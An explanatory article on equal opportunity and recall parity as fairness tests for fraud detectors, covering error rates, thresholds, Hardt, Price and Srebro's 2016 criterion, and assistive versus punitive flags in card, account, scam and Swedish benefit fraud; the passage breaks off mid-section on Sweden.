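# Equal opportunity and recall parity as a fairness test for fraud detectors

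## What a fraud detector does and the errors it makes

A fraud detector is software that estimates how likely a payment, an insurance claim or some other request is to be fraudulent, so that a bank or business can step in before the money is gone. No detector catches every fraud, and it may miss a larger share for some groups of customers than for others. For example, a bank's detector might catch 70% of the fraud on men's cards but only 60% of the fraud on women's. Equal opportunity, a fairness criterion that the computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro proposed in 2016, requires those two shares to be the same. In fraud detection, it is also called recall parity. It is hard to say whether the shares should match, partly because any bank can catch more fraud by stopping more honest customers.

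### From a payment to a decision

According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a guide for the online businesses whose payments the company processes, its Radar service combines hundreds of risk factors about each payment into a score from 0 to 99. By default, Radar treats scores of 65 to 74 as elevated risk and scores of 75 or more as high risk. It blocks high-risk payments and allows elevated-risk ones, though businesses on a suitable plan can have a person review the elevated-risk payments. In the guide's sample records, a payment with a score of 23 goes through, one with 68 is queued for review, and one with 92 is blocked before it reaches the card network. Radar can also request 3DS authentication, an extra step in which the cardholder proves their identity to the bank.

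The 75 in this scheme is a threshold, a cut-off that turns a score into a decision. *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues, 2024), an audit by researchers at the fraud-detection company Featurespace and two British universities, gives the rule in symbols. If f(x) is the score of payment x, on a scale from 0 to 1, and τ is the threshold, the detector flags x whenever f(x) ≥ τ. The bank may block a flagged payment, or hold it and check with the customer. Payments below the threshold go through, and Stripe warns its customers that some of these are fraudulent too.

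The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes a series of controls that card issuers use. The terminal first checks things like the PIN, the balance and the spending limit. Hand-written rules then refuse some payments outright, such as one to an unsecured website. Both steps run within milliseconds, before the payment goes through. The bank authorises the remaining payments and then scores them for fraud. Some scores come from rules written by experts (the handbook's example gives 0.95 to a purchase made less than an hour after one on another continent). The others come from a model trained on past payments that people labelled as fraud or genuine, which uses information such as the cardholder's average spending and the place of the last purchase. Since the payment has already gone through, a high score may not save that money, but it lets the bank block the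 card before the thief uses it again.

The fifth layer consists of human investigators, who look at the alerts, phone the cardholders, and record each payment as fraudulent or genuine. That record is the label against which the detector is later judged. Investigators can check only a few alerts a day, and if too many turn out to be false, they may start to ignore the rest. A false alarm therefore annoys a customer and also uses up time in which an investigator could have found a real fraud.

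### Four outcomes and five rates

Comparing each decision with its label gives four possible outcomes. In an invented example, a bank's customers make 1,000,000 card payments, of which 2,500 are frauds. The detector flags 9,900 payments, 1,650 of which are frauds.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment is fraud | Fraud caught (true positive): 1,650 | Fraud missed (false negative): 850 |
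| Payment is genuine | False alarm (false positive): 8,250 | Genuine case passed (true negative): 989,250 |

Statisticians call such a table a confusion matrix. "Positive" here means "flagged as fraud." All the usual rates divide one part of the table by another, and people who misunderstand a rate usually have the wrong denominator in mind.

The base rate is the share of all payments that are fraud, here 2,500 out of 1,000,000, or 0.25%. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of frauds that the detector flags, here 1,650 out of 2,500, or 66%. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine payments that the detector wrongly flags, here 8,250 out of 997,500, or 0.83%. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraud, here 1,650 out of 9,900, or 16.7%. The FP ratio is the number of false alarms for each fraud caught, here 8,250 ÷ 1,650, or 5. Precision and the FP ratio can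 each be calculated from the other, since precision equals 1 ÷ (1 + FP ratio).

It can be surprising that a false-positive rate below 1% goes with a pile of flags in which five out of six are wrong. Both figures are correct. The detector seldom errs on a genuine payment, but there are about 400 genuine payments for every fraud, and a small share of a huge number is still a lot. Divide the false alarms by the frauds caught, write each count as a rate times a number of payments, and this comes out:

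FP ratio = (false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)) ÷ (recall × base rate)

Halve the base rate while recall and the false-positive rate stay put, and the FP ratio roughly doubles.

Recall counts frauds, so a £5 theft weighs as much as a £5,000 theft. The value detection rate (VDR) instead measures the share of the money that is protected. UK Finance (2026), the trade body for British banks and payment firms, put the unauthorised fraud that the industry prevented in 2025 at £1.68 billion and the losses at £703.4 million. Unauthorised fraud is fraud in which a payment is made without the account holder's permission. About 70% of the money that thieves tried to take this way was therefore protected. The share was the same in the first half of 2026, judging by the £810.5 million prevented and £343.5 million lost in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). These rates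 reflect all of the banks' controls, not a single model, and they don't show how many honest customers the banks turned away.

### Accuracy when fraud is rare

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is close to useless for judging a fraud detector because fraud is so rare. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the EU's banking authority (EBA) and central bank (ECB), counts about 17.06 million frauds among 111.05 billion card payments in 2024. That is 0.015%, or about one payment in 6,500. The rate was 0.068% for remote payments, such as those on websites, and 0.003% for payments in person.

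A detector that called every payment genuine would be right 99.985% of the time on the European figures but would catch no fraud. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025) compared real models on data in which 0.173% of payments were fraudulent, so calling everything genuine would have scored 99.83%. Every model reached at least 99.9% accuracy. The paper rightly calls accuracy misleading here and also compares the models on how they handle the fraud cases alone.

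Judged by accuracy alone, the invented bank would do better with no fraud detector. Its detector makes 9,100 mistakes (850 missed frauds and 8,250 false alarms), so its accuracy is 99.09%. If the bank switched the detector off, it would miss all 2,500 frauds but raise no false alarms, and accuracy would rise to 99.75%. Accuracy counts a missed fraud and a false alarm as equally bad, though few people would agree that they are.

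### Moving the threshold

A bank can miss less fraud by lowering the threshold. More payments then count as suspicious, so recall and the number of false alarms both go up. Raising the threshold lowers both. The bank could avoid this trade-off only if the score ranked every fraud above every genuine payment, which no real score does.

As a detector catches more fraud, each additional fraud caught tends to bring more false alarms, because the easy cases are caught first. In *Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis for Imbalanced Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, Han and Wu (2026) tested combinations of several models on a public benchmark of anonymised transactions, holding back 118,108 payments, including 4,132 frauds, for the final test. At a threshold where their best combination caught half of the fraud, its precision was about 80%, which works out to about 2,070 frauds caught and 500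 false alarms. At a lower threshold, it caught 58% of the fraud with 70% precision, or about 2,410 frauds and 1,030 false alarms. The first threshold therefore produced about one false alarm for every four frauds caught, while the lower one added about one and a half false alarms for each of the 345 extra frauds.

These numbers are flattering because 3.5% of the payments in the benchmark are fraud, compared with 0.068% of Europe's remote card payments. If the system kept its recall of 50% and its false-positive rate of roughly 0.44% on those European payments, it would raise about 13 false alarms for every fraud it caught, by the formula above.

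The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A false alarm may block an honest customer or take up a reviewer's time, as Han and Wu note, and a missed fraud can mean a direct loss of money. *A High-Recall Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning Framework for Real-Time Online Banking Transaction Fraud* (2026) proposes choosing the threshold that misses the fewest frauds while keeping the false-positive rate within acceptable limits, on the ground that undetected fraud costs a bank far more than a false alarm. If one missed fraud is as bad as k false alarms, the bank should keep lowering the threshold as long as each extra fraud caught brings fewer than k extra false alarms. On Han and Wu's test data, a bank with k = 10 should move from the first setting to the second, but a bank that considers the two mistakes equally bad should stay at the first.

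So choosing the threshold is as much a business decision as a technical one, and some firms present it to customers that way. Stripe's *Radar risk settings* let a business choose between "Maximize protection", "Balance risk and revenue" and "Maximize revenue", and Radar then manages the blocking threshold automatically. Another way is to choose a tolerable FP ratio first and find the threshold that produces it. In part of their audit, Kamalaruban and colleagues fix the ratio at 5 for all customers together, find the matching threshold, and then calculate the rates for women and for men.

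### The same detector, for women and men

The invented bank's detector also has an FP ratio of 5, and its million payments can be split in the same way. Suppose half are on women's cards and half on men's, with 1,000 frauds among the women's payments and 1,500 among the men's. The detector uses the same score and threshold for everybody. All the figures in the table are made up, and the overall base rate of 0.25% is far above the European one so that there are enough frauds to work with.

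| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Frauds | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Frauds caught | 600 | 1,050 | 1,650 |
| Frauds missed | 400 | 450 | 850 |
| False alarms | 3,750 | 4,500 | 8,250 |
| Genuine payments passed | 495,250 | 494,000 | 989,250 |
| Base rate | 0.20% | 0.30% | 0.25% |
| Recall | 60% | 70% | 66% |
| False-positive rate | 0.75% | 0.90% | 0.83% |
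| Precision | 13.8% | 18.9% | 16.7% |
| FP ratio | 6.25 | 4.3 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 99.17% | 99.01% | 99.09% |

Frauds on women's cards got low scores more often than frauds on men's cards did, so more of them fell below the common threshold, without anyone at the bank intending to protect men better. The other rows are mixed. Genuine payments on women's cards are less likely to be flagged than those on men's cards, but a flagged payment on a woman's card is more likely to be genuine. This can happen because fraud is less common on women's cards and the detector catches a smaller share of it. Accuracy is higher for women.

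The remaining row is recall. At this bank, the detector catches 60 of every 100 fraudulent payments made with women's cards and 70 of every 100 made with men's. Is that 10-point difference unfair to women?

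## The equal opportunity criterion of 2016

A 10-point gap in recall fails the equal opportunity test, which comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). The paper's examples are loans, college places and promotions, not fraud. In each, a model predicts how a person will turn out and someone acts on the prediction. "Supervised learning" means training such a model on past cases with known outcomes, as banks do with past payments.

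In the paper, X is all the information the model has about a person, and A is a protected attribute such as race or gender. Y is the true outcome, for example whether the person repays a loan, and Ŷ ("Y-hat") is the prediction. R is the model's score, if it produces one.

### Two simpler ideas

Hardt and colleagues reject "fairness through unawareness", which means trying to avoid discrimination by deleting an attribute such as gender from the data, because other features can reveal the attribute. *Classification*, a chapter of a later textbook that Hardt co-wrote, gives browsing history as an example. When the chapter was written, American women were slightly more likely than American men to visit pinterest.com. A visit to that one site is weak evidence of a person's gender, but a browsing history contains many such clues, which together can reveal gender fairly reliably. A model that would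 have used gender can then use the browsing history instead and make nearly the same decisions.

Removing gender from the model's inputs also doesn't equalise error rates. The hypothetical bank uses the same scoring model and threshold for everyone, but its recall still differs between women and men.

The second idea is demographic parity, which requires the same share of positive decisions in each group:

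Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = 0} = Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = 1}

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability of a positive decision for somebody in group 0. Hardt and colleagues have two objections. The first is that a lender could satisfy the rule by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. This can happen without ill will, because a lender with little data on one group may be bad at telling its good applicants from its bad ones.

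The other objection is that demographic parity can forbid a perfect decision. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 60 of 100 in another. A lender who could see the future would approve only those 80 and those 60. Demographic parity rules this out, so the lender must either refuse people who would have repaid or lend to people who will default. The same problem arises in medicine. *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning* (Hardt, 2016) points out that heart failure is more common in men than in women, so nobody should want a predictor that finds it equally often in both.

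### The definitions

Both objections arise because demographic parity ignores what actually happens to people. The paper's own criteria compare only people with the same true outcome. Definition 2.1 is equalised odds. A predictor satisfies it if Ŷ and A are independent conditional on Y. In other words, once we know whether somebody really repays, learning their group tells us nothing more about the lender's decision. With two outcomes and two groups, that comes to

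Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y} = Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y}, for y = 0 and for y = 1

The equation for y = 1 equalises the true-positive rate, which is recall. The one for y = 0 equalises the false-positive rate.

Definition 2.2, equal opportunity, keeps only the first of these:

Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1} = Pr{Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1}

For loans, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of getting a loan whichever group they belong to. The criterion places no condition on people who would default. A perfect predictor passes both tests, because its recall is 100% and its false-positive rate is 0% in every group.

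The word "opportunity" fits this criterion only if 1 codes the good outcome. Hardt and colleagues think of Y = 1 as the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan or receiving a promotion, and of Ŷ = 1 as the matching good decision. The definition then protects people who deserve a good decision and might not get one. If 1 instead means "defaults", the same equation protects future defaulters. It requires lenders to turn down the same share of them in each group, which is not what "opportunity" suggests. *Classification* describes this swap as a frequent source of confusion, since it also exchanges the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative".

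Equal opportunity can make sense even when 1 stands for a bad outcome. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) recommends it for detecting disease. If a model finds 90% of the cases in one group and 60% in another, it misses 10% of the sick people in the first and 40% in the second. Sick people benefit when a doctor finds their illness. Fraud detectors also code the bad event as 1, so whether the criterion protects the right people depends on who benefits from a flag.

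Researchers studying educational and employment tests were already debating similar criteria in the 1960s and 1970s. *Classification* cites a 1978 review by Mary Lewis for the US aviation authorities that covered equal true- and false-positive rates. The 2016 paper added a general method for adjusting an existing score to satisfy the criterion.

### One threshold for each group

The method is a form of post-processing because it changes only how the lender turns scores into decisions, not the trained model. To use it, the lender needs each person's score and group, and past data showing how scores relate to outcomes in each group.

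A hypothetical lender approves everyone whose credit score is above a threshold. A high credit score is good, unlike a high fraud score. The table gives the share of people approved at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Group 1, would repay | Group 1, would default | Group 0, would repay | Group 0, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 60% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| 650 | 70% | 15% | 55% | 20% |
| 600 | 80% | 25% | 70% | 35% |
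| 550 | 90% | 40% | 80% | 55% |

Each threshold gives a group a false-positive rate and a true-positive rate. The group's ROC curve (short for "receiver operator characteristic", a term from signal processing) plots these pairs for every possible threshold, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate on the vertical axis. A higher curve means the score is better at separating people who will repay from people who won't. Group 1's curve is higher here. At a threshold of 700, the lender approves 10% of the defaulters in each group, but 60% of group 1's good applicants and only 40% of group 0's.

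With a common threshold of 600, the lender fails equal opportunity by 10 points, because recall is 80% in group 1 and 70% in group 0. To pass, it needs thresholds that give both groups the same recall. It could lower group 0's threshold to 550, which gives 80% in both groups, or raise group 1's to 650, which gives 70% in both. The criterion permits either, and Hardt and colleagues choose the pair with the lowest expected loss, given the loss from each kind of mistake. They show that the expected loss is a convex function of the shared recall, so any local minimum is also the global minimum and a computer can find it quickly. As long as the ROC curves have no jumps, one fixed threshold per group is always enough.

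Equalised odds is harder to satisfy because the false-positive rates must be equal too, and the two groups' ROC curves may meet only where the lender approves nobody or everybody. Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomising some decisions. Suppose the lender uses a threshold of 550 for group 0, which approves 80% of those who would repay and 55% of those who would default. In group 1 it approves everyone above 700 and tosses a coin for everyone else. That approves 60% of the good applicants outright plus half of the remaining 40%, which makes 80%. It also approves 10% of the defaulters outright plus half of the remaining 90%, which makes 55%. Both rates now match, but the lender has ignored score differences among group 1 applicants at or below 700, so a good applicant with a score of 690 may lose a loan on a coin toss.

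Equalised odds can do no better than the worst group's ROC curve allows, while equal opportunity lets the lender keep using a more accurate score for groups where it has one.

The 2016 paper gives a reason to doubt what many researchers assumed, that building fairness into the training would work better than changing thresholds afterward. If a score equals the true probability of the outcome given everything known about the person, the best rule that satisfies either criterion needs only that score and the person's group. If the score only approximates that probability, the resulting rule's expected loss exceeds the best rule's by at most 2√2 times the largest difference, at any threshold, between the error rates of the actual score and those of the ideal one.

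Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this in practice by training 11,000 models, some with fairness methods built in, on US census data and a survey of medical spending. Race was the protected attribute in the census tasks. They then took the most accurate model for each task and adjusted its thresholds by group, which matched or beat every other method they tried at every size of error gap. All their data came in tables, as payment records do, but none of their tasks involved an outcome as rare as card fraud. They also state that their results have no bearing on whether anyone should equalise error rates.

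### The credit score case study

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on American credit scores, using data from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). They describe the data as 301,536 TransRisk scores from 2003, and use TransRisk, a score from the credit bureau TransUnion, as a proxy for the better-known FICO score. But 301,536 is the number of people whose credit records the Federal Reserve sampled, and about a fifth of them had no score. *Classification* counts 174,047 people with both a score and a known outcome in the study's four groups (white, black, Hispanic and Asian). The Federal Reserve data also record sex, with 90,374 men and 94,031 women in the sample used to build the report's own model, but the 2016 paper looks only at race.

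A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. At a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime loans, 18% of people defaulted. The chance of default on a particular new loan was much lower, about 2%. The paper therefore assumes a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay. For this lender, approving a defaulter costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as refusing someone who would have repaid. The paper then calculates the most profitable thresholds under five rules.

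| Rule | What the lender does | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Sets each group's threshold at the score where 82% of that group repay | 100% |
| Race-blind | Uses one threshold for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Approves the same share of non-defaulters in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Approves the same share of non-defaulters, and the same share of defaulters, in each group | 80.2% |
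| Demographic parity | Approves the same share of each group | 69.8% |

Equal opportunity costs the lender 7.2% of its profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity costs. Equalised odds costs 19.8%, because the lender must classify every group as inaccurately as the one its score predicts worst. The race-blind rule costs almost nothing, but under both that rule and profit maximisation, black people who would have repaid found it much harder to get a loan than white or Asian people who would have. Under demographic parity, black people who would have repaid had the advantage.

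These percentages illustrate the method and are not general estimates of how much profit a fairness rule costs. Only summary statistics were available, so nobody could retrain the score with a fairness rule in mind. *Classification* warns that the profits reported under each rule may therefore be too low. It repeats the study with another made-up cost ratio, 6 to 1, but doesn't report profits for that version.

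The ranking of the criteria by profit can also change. In *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an interactive companion to the paper, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt simulate a bank that makes $300 on each repaid loan and loses $700 on each default. The bank lends to two groups that are equally likely to repay but whose scores are distributed differently. Equal opportunity is slightly less profitable than demographic parity in this simulation. This makes sense because demographic parity conflicts with perfect lending only when the groups repay at different rates.

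### Moving the cost to the decision maker

A lender that keeps 92.8% of its maximum profit might ask why it should give up the other 7.2%. Hardt and colleagues reply that someone has to bear the loss when a score predicts one group badly, and that it should be whoever can improve the score.

A lender that maximizes profit may have no reason to improve its model for a small group, because working out which members are good risks may cost more than the extra loans would bring in. The group's good applicants then go without loans, and they can't do anything about the model. Under equal opportunity, the lender bears the loss instead. The invented lender has to lower group 0's threshold to 550 to approve 80% of the good applicants there, and as a result it also approves 55% of the defaulters. If better data raised group 0's curve to match group 1's, the lender could approve the same 80% with only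 25% of the defaulters. The paper describes this shift as transferring the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision maker.

Equalised odds gives the lender a similar but much stronger incentive. Its decisions for everyone must be as bad as those for the group it predicts worst, so even a tiny group can greatly reduce its profits on all the others.

It's a good argument, but it assumes a lot. The lender must be able to get better data, and must find that cheaper than accepting the bad loans. The argument also treats a default as the lender's loss alone, when a loan that somebody can't repay may leave the borrower worse off too. And the paper's argument is about loans, where the organisation that chooses the model also pays for the extra mistakes. With fraud, some of the extra mistakes would affect honest customers.

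### Two situations that look the same

All these criteria are "oblivious" in the sense of the paper's Definition 2.3, which means they depend only on the joint distribution of the true outcome, the protected attribute and the prediction (or the score). For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, eight numbers describe that distribution. For the invented bank, they are the four outcome counts for women and the four for men. Anyone with those numbers can check equal opportunity without seeing the model or its inputs. This is convenient for outsiders, because companies often keep their models secret.

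The drawback is that very different situations can produce the same numbers. The paper proves this with two made-up scenarios. In both, the population is split evenly between group +1 and group −1, and about 88% of group +1 repay their loans, compared with about 12% of group −1.

In Scenario I, the lender knows each applicant's financial record, which reflects whether they will repay plus some random noise. The record is otherwise unrelated to their group. The lender also knows something that reveals the group, such as the language the applicant speaks at home. The most accurate score adds the two, so it equals the record plus 1 for group +1 and the record minus 1 for group −1. Two people with identical records get different scores if they belong to different groups. Hardt and colleagues say this looks like "profiling".

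In Scenario II, repayment depends only on wealth, so equally wealthy people repay at the same rate in either group. Group +1 is richer on average. The most accurate score is wealth itself, so the lender doesn't need to know anyone's group. Many people would not consider this score discriminatory, or would at least blame the distribution of wealth before blaming the lender.

The joint distribution of outcome, group and score is, by construction, identical in the two scenarios. If the lender approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay, it approves about 98% of the good applicants in group +1 and 50% of those in group −1. This gap of 48 percentage points violates equal opportunity in both scenarios. So if an oblivious test rejects the score in Scenario I, it also rejects the score in Scenario II.

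The correction is also the same in both scenarios. The lender sets the threshold at 1 for group +1 and at −1 for group −1, and approves 84% of the applicants who would repay and 16% of those who would default in each group. In Scenario I, this amounts to judging people by their financial records alone, which seems sensible. In Scenario II, it means requiring far more wealth from one group than from the other, and the paper accepts that this is a sort of affirmative action. Applicants right at the threshold have an 88% chance of repaying in group +1 and a 12% chance in group −1. These probabilities are also the same in both scenarios, so anyone who objects to them in Scenario II has to explain why they are acceptable in Scenario I.

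Inspecting the model's internals would be of limited help. A dataset containing all three features fits both scenarios, because wealth in one is the sum of the group marker and the financial record in the other. Choosing between the scenarios requires knowing what the features mean and what causes what.

Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), statisticians at Cornell University who studied fairness criteria with the same kind of causal diagram, concluded that equalised odds and related criteria are "ultimately misleading" and that the right criterion depends on the case. Calling them misleading seems too harsh if they are used only to decide whether to investigate further, but it is justified if they are used to decide whether a detector is fair.

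### The cautions in the paper

Hardt and colleagues write that satisfying the criterion is not conclusive proof of fairness, and that violating it is not proof of unfairness. They offer it as a way to discover and measure possible problems, which someone who knows the field must then investigate.

They also warn that the criterion is only as reliable as the record of outcomes. Equal opportunity compares people whose true outcome was good, but the record of those outcomes may be missing or biased. A bank, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out. It can't directly count the applicants it turned away who would have repaid, and these are the people the criterion is meant to protect.

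The 2016 case study partly avoids the problem by counting defaults on any account the credit bureau knew of, but it still leaves out people with too little credit history to have a score. In the Federal Reserve's sample, about 18% of black people lacked at least one of the two credit scores collected, compared with 9% of white people, and the Federal Reserve didn't know the race of many others.

*Classification* suggests that if people can't agree on an adequate record of the outcome, the right response may be to stop using supervised learning for that decision, because a bad record causes the same fault in both the model trained on it and the fairness test based on it.

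Setting separate thresholds may produce a rule that is poor, and much less accurate than the one it replaced. The method guarantees a nearly optimal rule only among rules that satisfy the criterion, and only if the original score was nearly optimal. Hardt and colleagues say an organisation can invest in better features and more data instead, and should adjust the thresholds only when this is no longer an option.

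## Who gains when fraud is caught

The 2016 paper dealt with loans, which the applicants wanted. Whether its criterion also calls for equal recall from a fraud detector depends on an argument in four steps:

1. Catching fraud on a customer's account protects that customer.
2. Defrauded customers have the same claim to protection whatever their gender.
3. The share of frauds caught measures that protection.
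4. So the share should be the same for women and men.

If the argument works, the invented bank's 10-point recall gap is unfair to women. The argument assumes that women and men have an equal claim to protection, which hardly anyone would dispute, and that catching fraud protects the customer. The second assumption holds for a stolen card, but many fraud detectors score people who are themselves the suspects, such as applicants for a bank account or parents claiming a benefit. Getting caught doesn't benefit those people, so applying the 2016 criterion on their behalf means comparing a different rate.

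### One definition, two tests

Applying equal opportunity to fraud detection first requires defining the good decision and who deserves it. F = 1 means a case is fraud, and F = 0 means it is genuine. D = 1 means the detector flags the case, and D = 0 means it doesn't. In the 2016 notation, Ŷ = 1 is the good decision and Y = 1 means deserving it.

In an assistive setting, a flag helps the person concerned. A bank that blocks a thief's purchase does its customer a favour. The good decision is then the flag, so Ŷ = D, and the people who deserve it are the victims of fraud, so Y = F. Putting these into the definition gives

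Pr{D = 1 | women, F = 1} = Pr{D = 1 | men, F = 1}

Each side is a group's recall, so here equal opportunity is recall parity.

In a punitive setting, a flag harms the person concerned, for instance by costing them an account or starting an investigation. The good decision is now to leave the person alone, so Ŷ = 1 − D. Honest people deserve that, so Y = 1 − F. The same definition becomes

Pr{D = 0 | women, F = 0} = Pr{D = 0 | men, F = 0}

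Each side is the share of a group's genuine cases that pass, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate. These shares match exactly when the false-positive rates match, a condition called predictive equality. The criterion doesn't depend on recall, so a detector could catch every dishonest woman and no dishonest man and still satisfy it.

The invented bank's detector fails both tests, but which gender it is biased against depends on whether a flag helps or hurts people. The detector flags 60% of frauds on women's cards and 70% of frauds on men's, so women are worse off if flags help people. It also flags 0.75% of genuine payments on women's cards and 0.90% of those on men's, so men are worse off if flags hurt people.

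Flagging card payments protects fraud victims but also stops honest shoppers at the till. An auditor could require both recall and the false positive rate to match across groups, a standard called equalised odds, and accept a less accurate detector. Otherwise the auditor has to choose which rate to equalise by deciding whether victims or honest shoppers have more at stake.

When a flag hurts the person flagged, equal recall means that dishonest women and dishonest men run the same risk of getting caught. Plenty of people would want that for the sake of even-handed enforcement. This argument differs from the one about protecting victims, because the group with higher recall is now worse off, being under heavier suspicion.

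### Stolen cards and new accounts

In their audit of card-fraud models, Kamalaruban and colleagues treat "recall parity" and "equal opportunity" as two names for the same metric. They count it, along with parity in the value detection rate, as a measure of protection against fraud, and they count parity in false-positive rates and parity in precision as measures of service quality.

They also write that in transaction fraud, unlike in hiring or lending, neither outcome is clearly favourable or unfavourable, and that auditors should weigh missed fraud against false alarms before choosing a metric. But if it's unclear which outcome is favourable, it's also unclear that equal opportunity means equal recall.

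For a stolen card, the label is still right. The bank's file records the gender of the cardholder, who is the victim, and not that of the thief. Blocking the card stops the theft. The cardholder may gain less than the sum at stake, because the bank may have to refund the money anyway, and Kamalaruban and colleagues name liability as a complication for this reason. But even a customer who gets a full refund would prefer not to have to ask for it.

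*Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) released the Bank Account Fraud datasets, which researchers use to test the accuracy and fairness of fraud models. Each of the six datasets contains a million applications to open an account. The applications come from a generative model trained on real ones submitted online to a large consumer bank, so that the datasets would not expose real applicants. Between 0.85% and 1.5% of the applications are fraudulent, depending on the month. The fraudsters impersonate someone or invent a person, then quickly use up the credit line or use the account to receive illicit payments.

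Jesus and colleagues call a flag a punitive action, since the bank turns the applicant down, and a pass an assistive one, since the applicant gets an account and a credit card. They note that holding a bank account is a basic right in the European Union, and that the bank bears all the costs of the fraud because it can't trace the fraudster. On this description, a correct flag mostly helps the bank, and a wrong one denies an honest person basic banking services. Equal opportunity should therefore protect honest applicants, and the rate to equalise is the false-positive rate.

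Fraud detectors can wrongly refuse many honest applicants. If 1% of applications are fraudulent, a model that caught half of the fraud and wrongly refused 2% of honest applicants would turn away about four honest people for each fraudster it caught. Jesus and colleagues note that losing a few percentage points of predictive performance can mean millions in fraud losses, so banks will tolerate only fairness methods that barely reduce performance.

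A further problem with recall by gender is that the gender on a fraudulent application may not be the fraudster's, or that of any real person. If a man applies in a woman's name, the bank records a woman. The bank's recall "for women" is then the share of fraudulent applications in women's names that it rejects. Some of those names belong to real women, who are better off if the bank rejects the thief, and others are invented.

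Suppose a bank receives 100 fraudulent applications in women's names, 70 with stolen identities and 30 with invented ones. Its model catches all 30 of the invented identities and 50 of the stolen ones. Recall for women is 80%, but the bank protected only 71% of the women whose identities were stolen. The false-positive rate doesn't have this problem, because honest applicants apply as themselves.

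The 70 women matter too. A woman who discovers an account in her name and has to convince the bank that it isn't hers has lost something, even if she never pays a penny. She is a victim just as the owner of a stolen card is, so recall parity makes sense for her, provided the bank counts stolen identities separately and uses the gender of their real owners. The datasets wouldn't support this check on women and men because their protected attributes are age, income and employment status, not gender.

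### Scam payments and borrowed accounts

In a scam, the fraudster persuades the customer to send the money. The gender on file is again the victim's, and the victim stands to lose the money, so the setting is assistive. But the customer wants the payment to go through. The bank can hold it and warn the customer, and the outcome then depends largely on whether the customer believes the bank or the fraudster. A customer who ignores the warning loses the money, even though the fraud is recorded as caught.

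A detector can catch a scam without protecting the customer, who may ignore the warning and pay anyway. For example, a detector that flags 80 of every 100 scams aimed at women and 80 of every 100 aimed at men has equal recall for both groups. But if three-quarters of the warned women cancel the payment and only half of the warned men do, the bank has saved 60 women and 40 men. An auditor measuring protection should therefore count stopped payments as well as flags.

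Banks also look for accounts that receive and pass on the proceeds of fraud. The holder of such an account may be the thief, an accomplice, or someone fooled into forwarding payments for what looked like a job. The victim is somebody else, perhaps a customer of another bank, and the account holder's file doesn't record the victim's gender. Higher recall on women's accounts would mean that the bank freezes a larger share of the misused accounts held by women, but the victims who benefit could be of either gender.

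The argument for recall parity fails for alerts on accounts that receive stolen money, because the person whose gender the bank compares is not the person it protects. The honest customers with a complaint are those whose accounts the bank freezes by mistake. People who forward stolen money without knowing it are an exception, because an early flag may spare them worse trouble later. If a bank combines its card, scam and receiving-account alerts into a single recall figure for women, that figure mixes victims with suspects.

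### Sweden's checks on parents

In a benefit claim, the only individual on record is the claimant, who is also the suspect. Fraud takes money from public funds. Sweden is an unusually well-documented example because the data include the results of random checks.

The benefit, called *vab* in Swedish, pays parents who stay home from work with a sick child. About 900,000 parents receive nearly 9 billion kronor a year, according to *Bidragsbrott* (2025), a report on benefit crime by Sweden's Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan). The agency usually decides claims from what parents state in the application, and it estimates that abuse costs about 800 million kronor a year.

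From 2013 the agency used machine learning to score applications for risk, and a flag for a high score was plainly punitive. Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024) reports that ordinary case workers checked some of the selected claims without assuming bad intent, while the highest-scoring claims went straight to a control department that worked on suspicion of a crime. Its investigators could search a parent's social media, obtain data from schools and banks, and interview the neighbours. Wrongly flagged parents complained of delays and legal hurdles in getting their money. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that some parents were left without money for basic essentials.

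#### The data and the gender gap

The agency refused nearly all of the reporters' requests for information. They got their data from the agency's supervisor, the Inspectorate for Social Security (ISF), which had collected it for a critical report in 2018. The data cover 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017 and show whether investigators found a mistake in each application. The agency chose 5,082 of these people using the model and the other 1,047 at random.

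The random group makes the data valuable because investigators normally learn only about the claims that a model selects, so they can't tell how much it missed. The random checks give an estimate of how common mistakes are among all claimants. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* puts the number of claimants at 977,730 for 2017. Men made up 43.94% of the random group, which suggests about 430,000 men and 548,000 women among the claimants. The reporters multiplied each total by that sex's mistake rate in the random checks to estimate how many men and women had made mistakes, then subtracted the mistakes that the model had found to estimate how many it had missed.

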